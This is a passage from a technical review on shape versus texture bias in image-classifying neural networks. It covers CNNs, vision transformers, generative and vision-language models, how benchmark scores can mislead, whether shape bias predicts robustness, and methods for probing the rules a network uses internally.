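AlexNet's shape bias was 8 to 16 points higher than ResNet-50's on every task, so architecture mattered about as much as the choice between these tasks. Comparing the tasks also tests whether class labels cause the preference for texture. ImageNet has many dog breeds with similar outlines, so training on its labels may lead a network to distinguish them by their coats. But learning without labels did not reliably reduce the preference for texture. Among the ResNet-50s trained without labels, SimCLR, which learns to match altered copies of an image, had the highest shape bias at 37.0%, but a network trained with labels and the same alterations reached 40.4%. The alterations apparently mattered more than the task. The test does not completely rule out an effect of the labels, because the new final layers were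 trained on them.

Networks modelled on the brain gave mixed results. Kayyam recommends feedback and recurrent connections, which send information back or sideways through a network. CORnet-R, which is recurrent, had a shape bias of 36.7%, while the simpler CORnet-Z had 14.9%. But CORnet-S, the member of the family that best matched brain and behavioural data, had only 20.3%. Kayyam's modified CNN, which lets only a few units be active at once, used shape more on the squares and circles but showed no improvement on textured digits or clothing.

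Researchers can also change an architecture after training. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, spread out the positions that a trained CNN compares when it pools, so that each comparison covers a wider area. They kept the filters fixed and trained only the last layer on six small datasets. Accuracy rose by 1.7 points on traffic signs and 0.5 on silhouettes, but fell by 0.9 on sketches and 12.8 on dog breeds. They interpret this as a shift towards shape, but they did not test which cue the network preferred. The filters had learned to work with the old spacing, so part of the loss on dog breeds could come from that mismatch rather than from a shift towards shape.

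Kayyam also argues that training on altered pictures changes a network's behaviour but leaves the mechanism intact, so the bias returns when the data change. This could explain why one ResNet-50 trained on conflicting cues ended up near the baseline shape bias after a final round on ordinary ImageNet pictures. But the data explanation also accounts for this result, since that final round rewarded the use of texture again.

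Separating the two explanations requires training images in which neither cue has an advantage. Letter figures could work if each class had its own large letter and its own small letter, which always appeared together in training, so that a network could solve the task with either. The test images would then mix letters from different classes. If CNNs classified by the small letter and networks without convolution by the large one after identical training, the architecture would explain the preference. If all the networks classified by whichever letter the experimenters made more visible, the data would explain it. Hermann and colleagues' letter experiment does not answer this question, because their labels specified which letter the networks had to name.

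On present evidence, the training images can reverse a CNN's preference between texture and shape, and the architecture has a smaller but noticeable effect. Kayyam may still be right that convolution makes texture easier to adopt when both cues are available, but that is a narrower claim than that better data cannot fix the bias.

### Large transformers and image generators

Many later models have much higher shape biases than the CNNs of 2018. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) tested several of them on the original conflict images. All the scores in this table come from that study.

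| Model | Shape bias, 2023 |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 21% |
| ViT-L, trained on a larger version of ImageNet | 42% |
| CLIP, 80 prompts per class | 57% |
| CLIP, one prompt per class | 80% |
| ViT-22B, trained on 4 billion pictures | 87% |
| Parti | 92% |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% |
| Imagen | 99% |

The last three models generate pictures from text. To turn Imagen or Stable Diffusion into a classifier, Jaini and colleagues added random noise to the test picture and had the model reconstruct it from a description such as "a bad photo of a cat". They repeated this for every class and chose the one whose reconstructions were closest to the original:

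answer = the class *y* with the lowest average of *w* × (distance between picture and reconstruction given *y*)²

The average covers many random noise samples at different strengths, and *w* sets how much each strength counts. Parti instead directly gives the probability of the picture given each description.

Noise may explain part of the high scores, because it hides fine surface detail more than large outlines. Jaini and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-50 on pictures with the same kind of noise. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when they also added noise to the test pictures. This agrees with Hermann and colleagues' results for noise. Noise cannot be the whole explanation, since Parti scored 92% without any. Imagen's 99% may also be partly due to picture size, because it was tested on pictures only 64 pixels wide, compared with 256 for Parti and 512 for Stable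 Diffusion.

The table cannot show how much model size contributes, because ViT-22B is far larger than ViT-L but was also trained on far more images. CLIP's two scores come from the same trained model and differ by 23 points only because the text describing the classes was different.

### Changing the cue by changing the prompt

Vision-language models that answer questions in words combine a vision encoder, often taken from CLIP, with a language model. The encoder converts the picture into numbers, which the language model uses together with the question to write an answer. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed such models the conflict images and asked which of 16 lettered options best described each one.

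Shape biases ranged from 52.9% to 73.8% in models from 2023 and 2024, such as LLaVA and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, and these scores may not hold for their successors. Asking for a short description instead of a lettered answer made little difference on average. Among the models that could do both tasks, the mean shape bias was 61.6% for the lettered question and 63.9% for the description, although some models changed more.

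Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that combining vision with language changes how a model uses visual cues, and note that most of the models had a shape bias above CLIP's roughly 60%. Their comparison of each model with its own encoder gives less support for a general shift towards shape. In 11 such pairs, shape bias rose in five and fell in six, with changes from −9.5 to +7.4 points and an average of almost exactly zero. Four of the changes were statistically significant, two towards shape and two towards texture, so some language models evidently alter the balance between the cues. Most of the shape bias probably comes from the encoders, which were themselves trained on pictures with text.

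Researchers can also use the prompt to shift the balance between shape and texture. Gavrikov and colleagues wrote instructions that favour one cue, such as "Identify the primary shape in the image." They also had another language model repeatedly write new prompts, using the shape bias and accuracy that earlier prompts produced to improve them. Prompts alone moved shape bias to as low as 49% and as high as 72%, without much effect on the share of answers that matched either cue. They were often better at steering models towards texture than towards shape.

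Changing the prompt alters neither the model's weights nor the picture, so a vision-language model has no single shape bias independent of its prompt. The encoder must also pass on information about both cues, or the language model could not switch between them. But instructions do not give full control, since they shift shape bias only within a range of 23 points.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), Kim and colleagues tested large models, using three versions each of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and DINOv2, which learns from pictures without text. They froze each model, trained a linear classifier on top with ImageNet, and tested whether shape bias differed from 50%. All three DINOv2 models significantly favoured shape on the conflict images, but only one of the three OpenCLIP models did (*p* = 0.037, against 0.276 and 0.565). On REFINED-BIAS, which shows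 each cue separately, all six favoured shape. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to faults in the conflict images. It may also arise because the classifier was trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures, where texture is a good guide to the class.

Even compressing a trained network can change its shape bias. Kim and colleagues progressively reduced the precision of the weights in ImageNet-trained ResNets from 32 bits to 2. Shape bias on the conflict images rose, but sensitivity to both shape and texture fell, so the higher bias accompanied a general loss of visual information.

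### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

Cue-conflict images need objects with recognisable outlines and surfaces, so they are of little use for tissue samples or farmland. Burgert and colleagues could test networks on such images because their method only suppresses cues. They compared five datasets from each of three domains: everyday photographs, medical images such as blood cells and skin lesions, and overhead images of the ground. They used a ResNet-50 with standard training throughout.

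Guessing succeeds more often in a collection with few classes, so they rescaled the scores:

accuracy kept = (accuracy with the cue suppressed − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

With ten classes, for example, chance accuracy is 10%, so a network whose accuracy falls from 90% to 50% keeps (50 − 10) / (90 − 10), or half, of its above-chance accuracy.

Shuffling the pieces did the most damage to networks for everyday photographs, as it had in the comparison with people. Networks for most medical collections did much worse when the images were turned grey, which makes sense because colour can be diagnostic in skin lesions and stained tissue. Chest X-rays were the exception because they are already grey. Networks for satellite and aerial images also depended on colour, and smoothing away texture affected them much more than the others. Fields and residential areas have characteristic patterns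 but no fixed outline.

These averages hide differences within the medical domain. Smoothing moderately reduced performance on images of tissue and blood cells but had little effect on images of retinas and skin lesions. Knowing that an image is medical therefore only loosely predicts which cue a network needs.

Pretraining also affects cue use. When Burgert and colleagues started from ImageNet weights instead of random ones, the satellite networks lost up to 7% more from shape suppression and up to 20% less from texture or colour suppression. The overall profiles stayed similar, so the satellite images had more influence than ImageNet. Among networks for everyday photographs, those trained from scratch were also more sensitive to the loss of texture and colour than those that started from ImageNet weights.

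Differences in object size complicate the comparison between domains. A house in an aerial picture can fit inside one of the shuffled pieces and keep its shape, while a wheel or a head in an ordinary photograph may be cut in two. The smoothing filter could also blur a parked car seen from above as if it were surface texture. Some of the apparent reliance on texture in satellite images may therefore be reliance on small shapes. Repeating the test with pieces and filters scaled to the typical object would show how much. Object size affects the colour test less, because turning a picture grey works the same way at every scale.

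### Differences between classes

A network can also use different cues for different classes in the same collection. Baker and colleagues found this with filled silhouettes, where VGG-19 favoured the shape class for most manufactured objects and the texture class for most animals. Geirhos and colleagues plotted shape bias for each of their 16 categories. After training on Stylized-ImageNet, ResNet-50 nearly matched people in many categories, but its average shape bias was 81%, compared with 95.9% for people, so it must have stayed well below them in some others.

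Scores for single categories are uncertain. Each shape category has 75 conflict images, and at the rate Hermann and colleagues found for ResNet-50, only about 45 of the answers would match either the shape or the texture. If the true shape bias were 22%, chance alone could shift a score based on 45 independent answers by 12 points in either direction. The uncertainty is larger than this because the images reuse the same ten objects and three textures per category. The categories also differ in how recognisable their cues remained after style transfer. Kim and colleagues found that some textures were consistently hard to recognise and only a small subset was easy, so a category may score high or low because of how recognisable the cues in its images are.

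Burgert and colleagues' results for all 1,000 ImageNet classes look more uniform. They report that a standard ResNet-50 relied more on local shape than on texture in 88% of classes, more on local shape than on colour in 94.2%, and more on texture than on colour in 77.6%. They conclude that the pattern holds broadly across classes.

Both findings can be true, because the ranking of cues can stay the same across classes while the gap between them varies widely. Suppose that shuffling removes 90% of a network's accuracy on clocks and 55% on lizards, while smoothing removes 10% and 50%. Shuffling does more harm in both classes, but by 80 points for clocks and only 5 for lizards. Burgert and colleagues also measured reliance, while Geirhos and colleagues measured preference. A category's preference score depends both on how the network uses its shape and on how strong the textures of the 15 opposing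 categories are.

The ranking holds in 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and fails in about 120. Texture reliance was unusually high for the Chesapeake Bay retriever, the sidewinder (a rattlesnake), the alligator and the bath towel, all of which have distinctive surfaces. The classes with unusually high colour reliance, which include ladles, coffeepots and chains, are harder to explain. The validation set has only 50 pictures per class, so the scores are noisy and the most extreme ones will include some flukes. Testing the same classes on new pictures would show which exceptions are real.

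Backgrounds and spurious cues can be even more specific to a class. Leaving out airplanes, trucks, buildings and the sea removed more than half of the average drop in Li's background test. If removing the copyright tag made a classifier miss every tagged horse in PASCAL VOC, the share of horses it found would fall by about 20 percentage points. Averaged over the benchmark's 20 classes, the loss would be only 1 point, which a developer could easily overlook.

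### When an average describes no class

Averaging can mislead, as two invented classes show. On the conflict images for class A, a network gives 45 shape answers and 5 texture answers. For class B, it gives 1 shape answer and 9 texture answers.

| | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| Class B | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| All answers pooled | 46 | 14 | 77% |
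| Mean of the two class scores | | | 50% |

The network strongly prefers shape in class A and texture in class B. The pooled score alone would suggest that it usually follows shape, and the mean alone that it has no preference. Pooling gives class A five times as much weight because more of its answers matched one of the cues. The mean weights both classes equally, although class B's score comes from only ten answers.

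Pooling classes can even reverse a comparison between networks, an effect called Simpson's paradox. Suppose a second network gives 19 shape answers and 1 texture answer for class A, and 8 shape answers and 32 texture answers for class B. Its shape bias is higher than the first network's in both classes, at 95% and 20%. But its pooled score is 27 out of 60, or 45%, far below the first network's 77%, because most of its counted answers come from class B, where both networks prefer texture.

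The mean of the class scores rises from 50% to 57.5%, so it avoids the reversal here, but it still hides the split between the classes. A table counting the shape, texture and other answers for each class would show both problems.

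## Whether shape bias predicts accuracy and robustness

Geirhos and colleagues improved their networks in several ways by training them on repainted photographs, but it is much less clear whether shape bias caused the improvement. They claimed in the title of their 2018 paper that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". This might seem plausible because people strongly prefer shape and also recognise objects well in poor conditions.

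### The most accurate network had almost the same shape bias

Geirhos and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with three versions trained on Stylized-ImageNet, the repainted copy of ImageNet. One trained on Stylized-ImageNet alone and another on both datasets together. The third, which they call Shape-ResNet, trained on both and was then fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet.

They also used each network as the first stage of an object detector, which has to draw a box around every object in a photograph. The detector's score is its mean average precision on PASCAL VOC 2007, where a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. The last column gives the error, relative to AlexNet's, on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and frost. Lower is better. The shape biases in the first three rows come from *On the Reliability of Cue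 Conflict and Beyond*, by Kim and colleagues.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Detection score | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 22.2% | 76.13% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Both, then ImageNet (Shape-ResNet) | 22.9% | 76.72% | 75.1 | 73.8 |
| Both | 36.6% | 74.59% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 81% | 60.18% | 70.6 | 77.3 |

Shape-ResNet performed best at classification and detection, but its shape bias was almost the same as the ordinary network's. The network with a shape bias of 81% was much less accurate on ImageNet and no better at detection. If shape bias itself produced the gains, the 81% network should have gained the most.

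Shape-ResNet may still have become better at recognising shapes. Its Shape-Sens, which Kim and colleagues calculate from contour drawings, was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary network. That would fit Geirhos and colleagues' explanation that detection improved because boxes follow an object's overall form. But Shape-ResNet also had more training, starting from ImageNet weights and then making 45 passes through the combined collections and 60 more through ImageNet. The extra training could explain the small accuracy gain of 0.59 points, though it seems less likely to explain the 4.4-point gain in detection.

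The robustness results are stronger. On a separate set of distorted pictures, the network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet beat the ordinary one under noise, changes in contrast and most other distortions, although it had not trained on any of them. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that blur was the exception because the paintings contain too much fine detail and the network relies on sharp edges.

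Results on ImageNet-C are similarly mixed. Training on Stylized-ImageNet alone lowered the error under Gaussian noise from 79.8 to 71.2 but raised it under defocus blur from 74.7 to 88.8. The network also did worse on brightened and heavily compressed pictures, so its average error was slightly higher than the ordinary network's. Some of these errors are not caused by the corruption, since the network also misclassifies many clean photographs. Training on both ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet reduced the error for 13 of the 15 corruptions.

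### Raising shape bias without repainting photographs

Repainting the training pictures changes a network's use of shape, but it also makes the pictures far more varied. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these effects in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* by training on edge maps, white-on-black drawings of an object's contours. Edge maps contain shape without texture but lack the varied surfaces of repainted photographs.

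They used 20 ImageNet classes and a small ResNet. They trained most versions first on altered pictures, then on a mixture of altered pictures and ordinary photographs. All versions reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs, so differences in basic accuracy cannot explain the results. The table gives each version's answers on 100 conflict images and its average accuracy under the 15 corruptions. The shape biases are calculated from the two counts of answers.

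| Altered training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

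Mummadi and colleagues emphasise that the edge-map network gave more shape answers than the network trained on repainted photographs but was much less robust. But the edge-map network's shape bias was lower by the usual ratio, at 75% compared with 94%, so comparing the two networks doesn't settle whether shape bias measured this way improves robustness.

Two other comparisons in the table are more convincing. Edge maps raised shape bias from 22% to 75% but slightly reduced accuracy under corruption. The blended pictures produced the most robust network, although it gave fewer shape answers and had a lower shape bias than the network trained on repainted photographs. The counts come from only 100 pictures, but Mummadi and colleagues found a similar pattern in five further experiments with other architectures or more classes. In each, adding edge maps to training on repainted photographs increased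 the number of shape answers and reduced robustness.

They conclude that varied surfaces make a network robust and that the higher shape bias is a by-product. Repainting photographs in the styles of other photographs worked nearly as well as using the styles of paintings, but the pictures apparently need to stay fairly close to natural ones. When the researchers varied the blend, accuracy on corrupted images fell as the training pictures approached either pure repainted edge maps or pure photographs. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) likewise warns against treating robustness gained from altered training pictures as a direct result of shape bias.

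Mummadi and colleagues also took the network trained on photographs, kept its filters fixed, and used blurred pictures to adjust only the numbers that rescale and shift the filters' responses. This raised accuracy under Gaussian blur from 43.0% to 77.3%. The network was trained and tested on the same corruption, so the gain isn't a fair measure of general robustness. It does suggest that the original filters already extracted much of the information the network needed, but that later layers gave it too little weight.

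### Forty-eight versions of ResNet-50

Each of these experiments used a handful of networks. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper looked for a general relationship across 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training. They kept the architecture fixed because it can affect both shape bias and robustness, which would make the two appear related even if neither influenced the other. They also ran every test themselves with the same image preparation, since published scores often come from slightly different procedures.

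They measured four kinds of performance: accuracy on pictures similar to the training set, accuracy on corrupted or naturally difficult pictures, recognition of objects in sketches and other art, and resistance to adversarial attacks. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the networks in the same order and −1 when the orders are reversed.

Shape bias had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on pictures similar to the training set. On the other tests, the performance of networks trained to resist adversarial attacks rose with shape bias and then fell, peaking at a shape bias of about 50% on artistic pictures and under attack. Among the remaining networks, shape bias correlated moderately with performance on artistic pictures but had no clear relationship with robustness to corruption or attacks.

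Even the correlation with artistic pictures is partly due to overlap between the tests. One of the three collections in that group was Stylized-ImageNet, whose images have textures applied by style transfer, as the cue-conflict images do. Sketches give better evidence because they remove the usual texture without replacing it with a painting's.

Shape bias also predicts robustness to blur only loosely. Gavrikov and Keuper removed the fine detail from pictures and measured how much of its accuracy each network kept. Networks with a higher shape bias generally kept more (*r* = 0.66). But the network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet, with a shape bias of 81%, kept 56% of its accuracy on average, while the ordinary network, with a shape bias of 21%, kept 63%. Geirhos and colleagues had also found that the Stylized-ImageNet network was weak under blur.

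Many training methods affect both shape bias and accuracy, so the negative correlation between them doesn't mean that preferring texture makes a network accurate. In Kim and colleagues' results, for example, eight ResNet-50s trained for longer on mixed or partly masked pictures reached accuracies of 77.5% to 80.3%, compared with 76.1% for the baseline, and had slightly lower shape biases. Their Shape-Sens was much higher than the baseline's, so they had not become accurate by losing the ability to recognise shapes.

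*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports that further training on ImageNet generally lowered CLIP's shape bias. Using higher-resolution pictures in this training raised ImageNet accuracy but made the model favour texture more. Shape bias stayed about the same when the further training kept CLIP's original method of matching pictures with text, so the ImageNet pictures alone do not explain the loss.

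### Opposite correlations from different sets of networks

Kim and colleagues found that the direction of the correlation between shape bias and accuracy depends on which networks are compared. When they fixed the architecture and varied the training, the more accurate networks preferred texture more, as in Gavrikov and Keuper's study, but when they fixed the training and varied the architecture, the more accurate networks preferred shape more. Kim and colleagues regard this contradiction as a sign that the conflict images are unreliable.

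The two correlations can both be correct, however. Suppose that two properties determine everything about a network: whether it is large and whether it trained on noisy pictures. Each property counts as 1 if the network has it and 0 otherwise:

accuracy = 60 + 16 × large − 7 × noise

shape bias = 15 + 10 × large + 25 × noise

| Network | Accuracy | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary training | 60% | 15% |
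| Large, ordinary training | 76% | 25% |
| Small, noisy training | 53% | 40% |
| Large, noisy training | 69% | 50% |

When training is the same, the large network has both higher accuracy and higher shape bias. Noisy training raises shape bias but lowers accuracy among networks of the same size. Across all four networks, the correlation between shape bias and accuracy is almost zero (−0.03). Shape bias has no effect on accuracy in any of these comparisons, because it does not appear in the formula for accuracy.

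The correlation across architectures also depends on which networks are included. The accuracy and shape bias that Kim and colleagues list for 14 CNNs have a Pearson correlation of about 0.53. Three of the 14 are BagNets, which score low on both measures because they use only small image patches. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.22. AlexNet has a higher shape bias than ResNet-50 but an accuracy of only 56.5%.

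### What separate sensitivities predict

Kim and colleagues measured shape preference with REFINED-BIAS, which tests shape and texture in separate pictures. Models with a greater preference for shape were more accurate, whether the training or the architecture varied. Kim and colleagues conclude that shape preference contributes more to performance than results on cue-conflict images suggest.

Across ResNet-50s with different training, accuracy rose with sensitivity to both shape and texture. Across the 14 CNNs, the listed values give a correlation with accuracy of about 0.91 for Shape-Sens but −0.54 for Texture-Sens, so the sign for texture still depends on which networks are compared. Kim and colleagues suggest that the reason is the size of the area a CNN's units can take in. CNNs with larger areas were more sensitive to shape, and those with smaller areas were more sensitive to texture.

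A positive correlation with both sensitivities is also to be expected if some networks are simply better at classification, because better networks tend to rank the correct label highly whichever cue a picture contains. The result is good evidence that accurate networks can recognise both kinds of picture, but weaker evidence that they are accurate on ordinary photographs because they use both cues.

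### Lower precision raises the score as accuracy falls

Quantisation compresses a network by lowering the precision of its weights, without changing its architecture or original training. In Kim and colleagues' quantised ResNets, shape bias on the conflict images rose as ImageNet accuracy fell, while the REFINED-BIAS preference score for shape fell along with accuracy.

A network's shape bias can rise even as it gives fewer shape answers. Suppose a network gives 12 shape answers and 48 texture answers on 100 pictures, a shape bias of 20% (12 of 60). If compressing the network reduces these to 9 and 21, its shape bias rises to 30% (9 of 30).

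Kim and colleagues argue that REFINED-BIAS tracks the effects of quantisation accurately and that the conflict images do not. This is partly because shape bias on the conflict images rises under quantisation, which contradicts the idea that shape bias accompanies better recognition. But that idea is disputed, so it can't be used to judge a benchmark. The conflict score may be accurate, and may have risen because texture answers disappeared faster than shape answers.

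### From many networks to one

A correlation across trained networks can help predict how another network of the same kind will perform. A high shape bias alone gives some reason to expect lower ImageNet accuracy from a new ResNet-50, provided that its training resembles that of the networks in Gavrikov and Keuper's study. There are exceptions even among those networks. Gavrikov and Keuper mention a ResNet-50 trained with 100 million additional images that performed better than the baseline in general but had the same shape bias of 21%.

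The correlation does not show which cues the new network uses to classify a particular photograph, or what would happen if its use of shape changed. For example, the constructed Models P and Q have the same shape bias when the cues conflict at full strength, but if snow hid an animal's fur and left its outline clear, only P would still recognise the animal.

To test whether relying more on shape makes a network more robust, researchers would have to change how much it relies on shape without changing its other abilities. Repainted photographs, noise, longer training and new architectures all change several things at once. Mummadi and colleagues came closest by raising shape bias in different ways while keeping clean accuracy nearly constant, and they found that the more shape-biased network was often less robust.

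## From answers on conflict images to the computation inside

Shape bias, accuracy and robustness scores are calculated from a network's answers. Different algorithms can give the same answers, so these scores can rule out some algorithms but cannot identify the one a network uses. Researchers can rule out more by examining the numbers a network computes internally, or by changing those numbers and recording how the answer changes.

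### Adding up evidence from small patches

One simple candidate is a rule that looks for small patterns anywhere in a picture and ignores how they are arranged. BagNets follow this rule by design, so their scores show how much it can achieve. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built them from ResNet-50 by replacing most of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which take in no neighbouring positions. As a result, no unit responds to an area wider than 9, 17 or 33 pixels. The network scores each patch for each class and averages over the picture:

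class score = average over all patches *p* of evidence(class, *p*)

Under this rule, a photograph of five loose wheels would provide more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a whole bicycle. The rule also makes each answer easy to trace to particular patches. BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the photographs hold the fish up.

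The table compares this rule with an ordinary ResNet-50 on three tests. The first two rows give the share of pictures whose correct class was among the top five predictions, and the third gives the share of anagram pairs passed.

| Test | BagNet, 9-pixel windows | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on ImageNet | 70.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained and tested on stylised ImageNet | 10.0% | 79.0% |
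| Trained on ImageNet, tested on anagrams | 2.8% | 16.7% |

The ImageNet scores exclude very little, because ResNet-50's advantage could come from larger patches, from the arrangement of parts or from both.

On the stylised pictures, whose textures come from random paintings, the gap is large enough to show that the ResNet-50 trained on them does not work by summing 9-pixel patches. Even a network limited to 33-pixel patches scored only 48.9%. The ResNet-50 could still be summing much larger patches or using the arrangement of parts. This conclusion does not carry over to a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs, which has different weights. Geirhos and colleagues found that such a network scored only 16.4% on the stylised pictures, so it may well depend on small patterns that repainting destroys.

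The anagrams test the ImageNet-trained network directly. A rule that ignores where the pieces are cannot pass them, and the BagNet stayed near chance. ResNet-50 passed 12 pairs, and on at least some of them it probably used the arrangement of the pieces or patterns wider than 33 pixels that cross the joins. It failed the other 60, but that does not show that it was summing small patches, because the paintings may have been hard for it to recognise.

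Brendel and Bethge also found that ordinary networks depend on many of the same patches as BagNets. They covered the 100 small squares that were most important to a BagNet, about 13% of the picture, and ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class fell to between 0.26 and 0.29, depending on the BagNet. When they instead used four explanation methods on ResNet-50 itself to choose the squares, the probability stayed between 0.38 and 0.55. The two kinds of network therefore use similar parts of the picture, but they may combine them differently, because a network that relied on the arrangement of a cat's face would also do worse with the eyes covered.

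### Pictures on which two models disagree

A test can separate two candidate algorithms only if they give different outputs on it. An image of a cat with elephant skin separates a rule that uses only shape from one that uses only texture, but it doesn't separate the constructed Models P and Q, which both output "elephant". Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, automated the search for images that separate models. They started with random noise and adjusted the pixels step by step until two models confidently assigned the image to different classes.

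Suppose that model A should find a 7 in the picture but no 3, and model B should find a 3 but no 7. The score to maximise is the smallest of four numbers:

disagreement = min{*p*_A(7), 1 − *p*_A(3), *p*_B(3), 1 − *p*_B(7)}

Here *p*_A(7) is the probability that model A assigns to the presence of a 7. If A gives 0.95 for a 7 and 0.05 for a 3, while B gives 0.90 for a 3 and 0.20 for a 7, the four numbers are 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, and the score is their minimum, 0.80. Using the minimum prevents one very confident model from making up for an uncertain one. Golan and colleagues treated pictures scoring at least 0.75 as sufficiently controversial.

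One study tested nine models of how people recognize handwritten digits, using 100 ordinary pictures and 720 controversial ones, on which two models disagreed. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in each picture. Their answers could not match both models in a pair, so each controversial picture provided evidence against at least one. When both models had learned only to map pictures to labels, the controversial pictures usually looked meaningless to people, which counted against both models.

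The model that best predicted people's ratings had learned what pictures of each digit look like and chose the digit that best explained the picture. In a second experiment, on small photographs of objects, the best model combined this approach with ordinary classification. Even these models predicted a person's ratings less well than other people's average ratings did, so none of the models tested fully accounts for human recognition. On ordinary digits alone, the models trained only to assign labels did better than the model that was best overall, so a test without controversial pictures would have favoured different models.

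Researchers could use the same method with a network in place of the people. They would build models that follow different rules for shape and texture, generate pictures on which the models disagree, and compare the network's answers with each model's. This could eliminate rules, but only those the researchers had thought to include. Pictures generated from noise are also very unlike photographs, so a network's responses to them might reveal little about its ordinary behaviour.

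### Several rules that give the same answers

A constructed example shows how easily a small test set can leave the rule open. Three imaginary classifiers use the same two cues:

- *Weighted sum.* This is Model P, which scores each class by 0.9 × shape strength + 1.0 × texture strength.
- *Fixed priority.* The classifier follows texture whenever there is any, and otherwise follows shape.
- *Quality switch.* The classifier gives priority to texture in high-contrast pictures and to shape in low-contrast ones. If the preferred cue is absent, it uses the other.

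The pictures in the table have high contrast except for the last, where low contrast weakens both cues equally.

| Picture | Weighted sum | Fixed priority | Quality switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat shape, cat texture | cat | cat | cat |
| Cat shape, elephant texture | elephant | elephant | elephant |
| Cat shape alone | cat | cat | cat |
| Cat texture alone | cat | cat | cat |
| Cat shape, elephant texture at half strength | cat | elephant | elephant |
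| Cat shape, elephant texture, low contrast | elephant | elephant | cat |

All three classifiers give the same answers to the first four pictures. Weakening the texture makes the weighted sum answer differently from the other two, and lowering the contrast does the same for the quality switch.

Even these six pictures can't distinguish the weighted sum from a rule that applies the same weights but follows only the strongest cue. In each conflict, only one cue supports each class, so both rules give the same answer. To tell them apart, we need a picture in which two weaker cues for one class compete with a stronger cue for another. Suppose a cat shape has strength 0.6, cat fur on part of the body has strength 0.6, and elephant skin on the rest has strength 0.9. The weighted sum gives the cat 0.54 + 0.60 = 1.14 and the elephant 0.90, so its answer is "cat". The other rule follows the elephant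 skin, the strongest single cue, and its answer is "elephant".

In real images, it is hard to change the strength of one cue without changing another. For example, Tartaglini and colleagues' white masks faded the texture around an object but also made its outline clearer.

Brendel and Bethge ran a related test of addition on real networks, using parts of a picture instead of shape and texture. If a network adds up evidence from separate parts, covering several at once should lower the class score by the sum of their individual effects:

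*s*(picture) − *s*(all parts covered) = Σᵢ [*s*(picture) − *s*(part *i* covered)]

Suppose a bicycle picture has a score of 10, which falls to 7 when the wheels are covered and to 8 when the frame is covered. If the two effects add, the score will be 5 when both are covered. If it is 7 instead, the frame contributed only when the wheels were visible.

Brendel and Bethge covered a quarter of each picture with evenly spaced squares of its local average colour, and calculated the correlation between the two sides of the equation. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, and in this respect behaved much like a BagNet. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions, which is evidence against simple addition. The close match for VGG-16 is less conclusive, because the two sides can correlate perfectly without being equal, for example if covering all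 the squares together always had half the predicted effect.

### Shape inside networks that answer by texture

Hermann and colleagues decoded both the shape and the texture of style-transfer images from networks trained on centre crops of ImageNet photographs. The table compares the decoders' accuracy with how often the same networks classified the images by shape and by texture.

| Network and layer | Shape decoded | Texture decoded | Shape answers | Texture answers |
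|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, convolutional layers | 77.9% | 65.6% | 19.3% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50, last layer before pooling | 66.2% | 80.9% | 16.3% | 41.1% |

Shape was easier to decode than texture from AlexNet's convolutional layers, but the network's answers matched texture more often. A lack of shape information in those layers therefore cannot explain its preference for texture. The network may instead carry shape information forward and give it little weight.

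Shape became harder to decode in the fully connected layers at the end of AlexNet, and in ResNet-50 after the network averaged its responses over all positions. Hermann and colleagues suggest that these last steps remove shape information. The averaging in ResNet-50 discards where the responses occurred, but it also leaves the decoder with 1/49 as many numbers, so part of the drop in accuracy may be because the decoder's learning problem is harder.

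Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how many units encode shape and how many encode texture at different depths of a network. They restyled photographs with five textures, then formed shape pairs (the same photograph in two textures) and texture pairs (photographs of two different classes in the same texture). Units whose responses correlated strongly across shape pairs contributed to a shape score, and those whose responses correlated across texture pairs contributed to a texture score. The method uses these scores and a fixed baseline to estimate the share of each layer's units that encodes each cue.

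They also trained a small read-out on each stage of the frozen network to find objects in ordinary photographs. One version marked which pixels belonged to any object, which measures how much information the stage holds about the object's silhouette. The other assigned each pixel a class. They scored both by dividing the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area the two regions cover, then averaging over the classes.

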